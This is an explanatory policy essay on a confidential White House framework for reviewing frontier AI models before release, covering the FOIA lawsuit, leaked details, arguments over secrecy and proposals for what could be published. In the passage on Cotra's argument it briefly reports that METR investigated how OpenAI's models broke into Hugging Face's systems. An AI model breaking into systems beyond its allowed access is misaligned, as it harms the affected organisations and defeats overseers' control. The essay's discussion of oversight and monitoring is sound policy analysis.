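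The order does not authorise mandatory licensing. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days for the review. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, said the order was meant only for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Anthropic's Mythos, and not for every new version. His description is vague, but it is one of the few public descriptions of the threshold from someone who took part in the discussions.

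Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government restricted access to two models without using the framework. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), five senators describe how the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The department lifted the last restrictions on 30 June, after private negotiations.

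The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's main AI testing unit, had been publishing information about models' capabilities. In June, officials told it to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### What the public knows about the framework

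On 3 August a White House official said that the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). They told the companies that the White House would not publish the framework.

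Officials did not let the companies they briefed scan or photograph the document, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), so those companies were largely working from memory. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies officials had not briefed might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about, which would defeat the purpose of a voluntary scheme.

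Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from leaks. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reports that the framework covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It requires secure storage and detailed access logs for models under review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which is sensible because tests of an early version may be a poor guide to the product people will use.

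One source told Axios that the definition of a frontier model amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". If that is accurate, the framework combines vague wording with a classified threshold. The order describes the benchmarking process as classified, and Axios reports that the threshold is too. The public doesn't know whether the NSA's director has chosen a number or a described level of capability, or has not yet chosen either.

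Neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's findings or even reveal that it took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In early September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had submitted its Astra model and that the process had been "productive". OpenAI itself rated the model a critical cyber risk, but the public did not learn what officials had tested or concluded. A company can therefore choose to disclose only the reviews that went well.

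### The request for records

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes the concentration of executive power, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four agencies for the framework's text and legal authority, the names of the participants and the terms of participation. It sued the agencies on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The group argued in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the value of the records "is measured in weeks" because new models were already going through the review.

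The first response arrived in mid-September. It was 132 pages long, and the government had redacted almost all of it. Marcus (2026) published images of the pages in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. They showed little except that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

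Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, answering for all four agencies, replied that it had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and would release none of them. It refused despite an agreement it had reached with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

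The government had to list the records it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. A draft executive order from May, which the government cited as the record of its legal authority, takes up another seven pages. The remaining 46 pages are messages to AI developers that name the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model early.

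The government relied partly on a national security exemption to withhold the framework. That exemption covers only properly classified information, yet in August a White House official had defended the secrecy to Axios by saying that officials need not "broadcast" something just because it is unclassified. Officials may have classified part of the document later, or the August remark may have been imprecise. The government also said it could not separate out any part of the seven pages for release. That is hard to believe, because the document carries out a public order and some of it presumably repeats or explains the order's terms.

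The case for withholding the partners' names is more convincing. The government says the names come from companies' confidential customer lists. Publishing them might also help attackers by revealing which organisations hold an unreleased model that is unusually good at hacking.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these exemptions by early November, and the government does not appear to have released the framework since. Separately, six AI companies signed a one-page White House accord on 29 September, promising safety policies, risk reviews and outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). They have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The milestones in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) do not include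 publishing the auditors' findings.

### The case for keeping the framework confidential

The White House has explained little in public. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, its position is that parts of the evaluation have to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information. A Semafor commentary makes a fuller case, arguing that the real purpose of the reviews is to give the government a head start on what is coming. Early knowledge of a model's hacking ability could help the United States both attack and defend computer networks, and a government would want to keep that knowledge private anyway.

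There is a good reason to classify the test tasks and some of the results. If the NSA discovers that a new model can break into a widely used kind of router, publishing the finding would warn foreign governments and help criminals before anyone had fixed the flaw. This risk is a much weaker reason to hide how a company enters the process, how long a review lasts or who makes the decision.

The order weakens the usual reason for hiding a threshold, which is to stop companies from aiming just below it. It lets developers ask whether their models are covered, and officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the companies with a motive to game the threshold may learn more about it than the public does. They also have less need to game it, because the review is voluntary and they can decline to take part.

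The Semafor commentary also argues that the science is too young for anyone to certify a model as safe. It compares AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of regulation and technical progress. On this view, the government has no reliable safety test to hide.

That is probably right, and it is a reason not to issue certificates, but it doesn't justify keeping the criteria secret. Even without a certificate, a company can announce that its model has completed a government review, and people who don't know the criteria may take this to mean that the government found the model safe. If officials published a short description of what they test, which seems to be mainly hacking, readers would know that the review had not covered everything. The commentary accepts that a wholly secret process does not inspire confidence, and notes that governments do not approve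 medicines or test cars that way.

### Objections from different camps

The opposition crosses the usual political lines. On 9 September, 28 organisations signed the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards. ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, headed the list. The others ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group, to Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government. The signatories accepted that officials might have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but wanted its standards, requirements, structure and operational details made public. They also argued that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress needs to see it while it drafts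 its own rules.

Safety advocates worry that the secret rules may be too weak. ARI's president, Brad Carson, argues in Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* that a rulebook can restrain companies only if people outside them know the rules. Aya Ibrahim writes in AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the public can't check whether the benchmarks are good or relevant, or see who is helping to shape the framework. As with OpenAI's undisclosed levels, outsiders could not tell if the NSA had set its threshold too high.

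Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that officials will have too much power over companies. He told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also calls the arrangement the functional equivalent of licensing and says Congress has not explicitly authorized it.

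The order's text disclaims licensing, which counts against this objection. But developers saw what happened to Anthropic in June. A company that refuses a voluntary review has to consider whether the Commerce Department might restrict its model by other means, which it can't predict without knowing the criteria.

If officials finish reviewing one company's model in five days but keep a rival's similar model for thirty, the second model may be more dangerous, or officials may favour the first company. With published criteria and review times, the rival or a member of Congress could at least ask for an explanation. Allen adds that this administration has retaliated against AI companies before. None of these critics has produced an example of favouritism within the framework, although the withheld records are one of the first places they would look for one.

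The Center for Democracy and Technology also makes a legal objection that doesn't depend on distrusting this administration. Tim Harper, who works there, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Disclosing which statute an agency relies on wouldn't help anyone break into a network. The government can claim confidentiality for its lawyers' advice and still state its legal conclusion.

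The five senators were more concerned about predictability. They warned that foreign governments and businesses may choose a Chinese model if they think the United States might suddenly cut off an American one for unknown reasons. The senators asked the administration for a public account of its standards within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

### What the government could publish safely

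The senators' format would also suit the framework, because most of its parts can be split into a public description and a secret detail. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), an AI governance consultant cites US export controls as a precedent. For decades, the government has published technical thresholds for these controls, such as the length of an encryption key in bits, while keeping its assessment methods classified. An exporter could work out whether a product needed a licence without learning how the government would analyse it.

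De Mooy suggests a similar system for AI. A public threshold for computing power or capability would tell developers whether to expect a review, which would use classified tests. For instance, if the threshold were 10^26 computing operations, a company planning a training run twice that size would know months ahead that officials would want to see the result. She warns that computing power is only a rough screen. More efficient methods can produce a dangerous model below the threshold, and further training can add abilities at little cost. Officials would therefore need to be able to examine smaller models and update the threshold.

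A threshold that describes a level of capability would track the danger more closely than a benchmark score. The government could publish such a threshold without naming any test tasks, as OpenAI does for critical cyber risk. A score alone would be less useful because readers unfamiliar with the benchmark cannot tell whether 60% is high or low.

Londoño (2026) takes much the same position in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute. He accepts secrecy for details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for evaluating one.

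The table applies this division to the main parts of the framework.

| Part | Could be public | Could stay confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | The definition, the kinds of hacking ability that count and who decides | The exact score, if companies could aim below it |
| Tests | What they measure and how human experts perform | The tasks, the solutions and any classified targets |
| Review | Time limits, possible outcomes and how to appeal | Technical exchanges with the developer |
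| Results | Yearly numbers of reviews, their length and their outcomes | Unrepaired flaws and how to exploit them |
| Trusted partners | The criteria for choosing them and how many there are | Names, where publication would create a risk |
| Legal basis | The laws the government relies on | Its lawyers' private advice |

The order doesn't specify what happens after 30 days. De Mooy proposes that the developer then be free to release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. Officials would have to choose from a fixed list of outcomes, such as release with conditions or a limited delay, and explain the choice in writing. The government would also have to tell the public promptly whenever a review led to a restriction.

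Yearly statistics can be misleading when the numbers are small, and they can also identify individual models. If the government reviewed only four models in a year and delayed one, people in the industry could probably guess which. That is usually acceptable, since customers would notice the delay anyway, but officials could combine two years' figures if a number pointed to a specific weakness.

### Cotra's argument about secret evidence

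Many of these critics want to know the rules so that they can hold officials and companies to them. Cotra also favors openness because nobody yet knows what good rules would be. She writes about outside investigations of AI companies and the risk that humans lose control of AI, not the government's cyber tests, but her argument is relevant to any attempt to set safety standards in private.

Cotra thinks that reducing this risk to an acceptable level will probably take shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally. To write them, people first need to agree on how large the risk is now, what each company is doing about it and how well that works. They can't do this with only an evaluator's overall verdict. She therefore wants investigators to publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible, and gives three reasons.

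Her first reason is that companies learn from each other mainly through what they publish. Law and competition make private exchanges difficult, and she reports that attempts at them have struggled. If one developer finds a better way to monitor its models, the others need enough detail to try it on their own systems. Publication also brings in scientists who don't work for AI companies. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but would gain much less than the companies from faster development, so they might favour stricter standards. Finally, publication lets others judge the evaluators. If a reviewer approves nineteen models out of twenty, nobody can tell from the verdicts alone whether the nineteen were safe or the reviewer was lenient.

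One could reply that confidential review by experts is enough. Most people can't assess a test of a model's hacking ability, and specialists with security clearances can see material that no government would publish. METR's warning about Anthropic's monitoring, which drew on withheld examples, supports this. A competent and independent panel may well make a better decision about a single model than a public debate based on redacted documents would.

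Confidential review is much less adequate for developing standards. A small group can share a mistaken assumption for years without outsiders being able to notice. The errors in FrontierMath, which few outsiders could inspect, illustrate this risk. The reply also assumes that the experts are competent and independent, but the public can't judge this for the federal framework because it doesn't know who most of the experts are.

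Cotra acknowledges some of the limits of her argument. She accepts that investigators will have to redact material to protect companies' intellectual property, and that outsiders must still trust the investigators not to lie. When METR investigated how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, it published an account of its methods but not its prompts or code.

The limits on disclosure are tighter for cyber tests, because the detail that would let another laboratory repeat a result may be a working attack. Her argument is therefore strongest for evidence about how companies train, monitor and restrain their models, and weaker for the contents of the NSA's benchmark. Officials could still publish old benchmark tasks, and describe how they scored them, once companies had repaired the flaws involved. CAISI's reports before June suggest that the government can tell the public something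 useful about models' capabilities without revealing everything.

### Whether disclosure would raise public trust

Several critics also predict that secrecy will reduce public trust in the government. The coalition led by ARI wrote that a lack of accountability would "likely lead to a loss of public trust", and Londoño argued that building trust is the whole point of an evaluation. Neither cites a survey or an experiment as evidence.

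Polling shows that trust is low but doesn't show whether the framework's secrecy is a cause. CBS News reported in September that nearly two-thirds of Americans in its recent polling believed government policy would probably not ensure that AI is used appropriately. The question was about policy in general, so people may have been thinking about jobs, Trump or that summer's hacking incidents, and many may never have heard of the framework. To link the figure to secrecy, a pollster would have to compare people who knew the criteria with similar people who did not.

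These critics therefore base their claim that undisclosed thresholds reduce trust on argument and on comparisons with other fields. The comparisons give the claim some support, since trust in NIST's face recognition programme suggests that people can accept secret test content if they can see how the test works. But we can't tell from a single case how much of that trust comes from NIST's openness and how much from its independence.

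An experiment could separate the two. Researchers could ask people to read about a developer whose new model had stayed below a safety threshold, then say whether they trusted the developer to release it. Each person would read one of four versions of the story, assigned at random. One would say only that the threshold was confidential, another would add that an independent auditor had confirmed the result, and the other two would disclose either a strict or a lax threshold. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in trust from 50% to 55% at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need nearly 1,600 people for each version.

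An experiment on disclosure and trust would need to include a lax version of the framework, because publishing a threshold doesn't make it a good one. Stelling and colleagues found that even published company policies give outsiders little basis for holding a developer accountable. If the leaks are accurate, publishing the federal framework might lower trust in it, because readers would see that its central terms are undefined. That drop would look like a failure if the experiment measured only whether disclosure raised trust, even though readers would have judged the framework more accurately.
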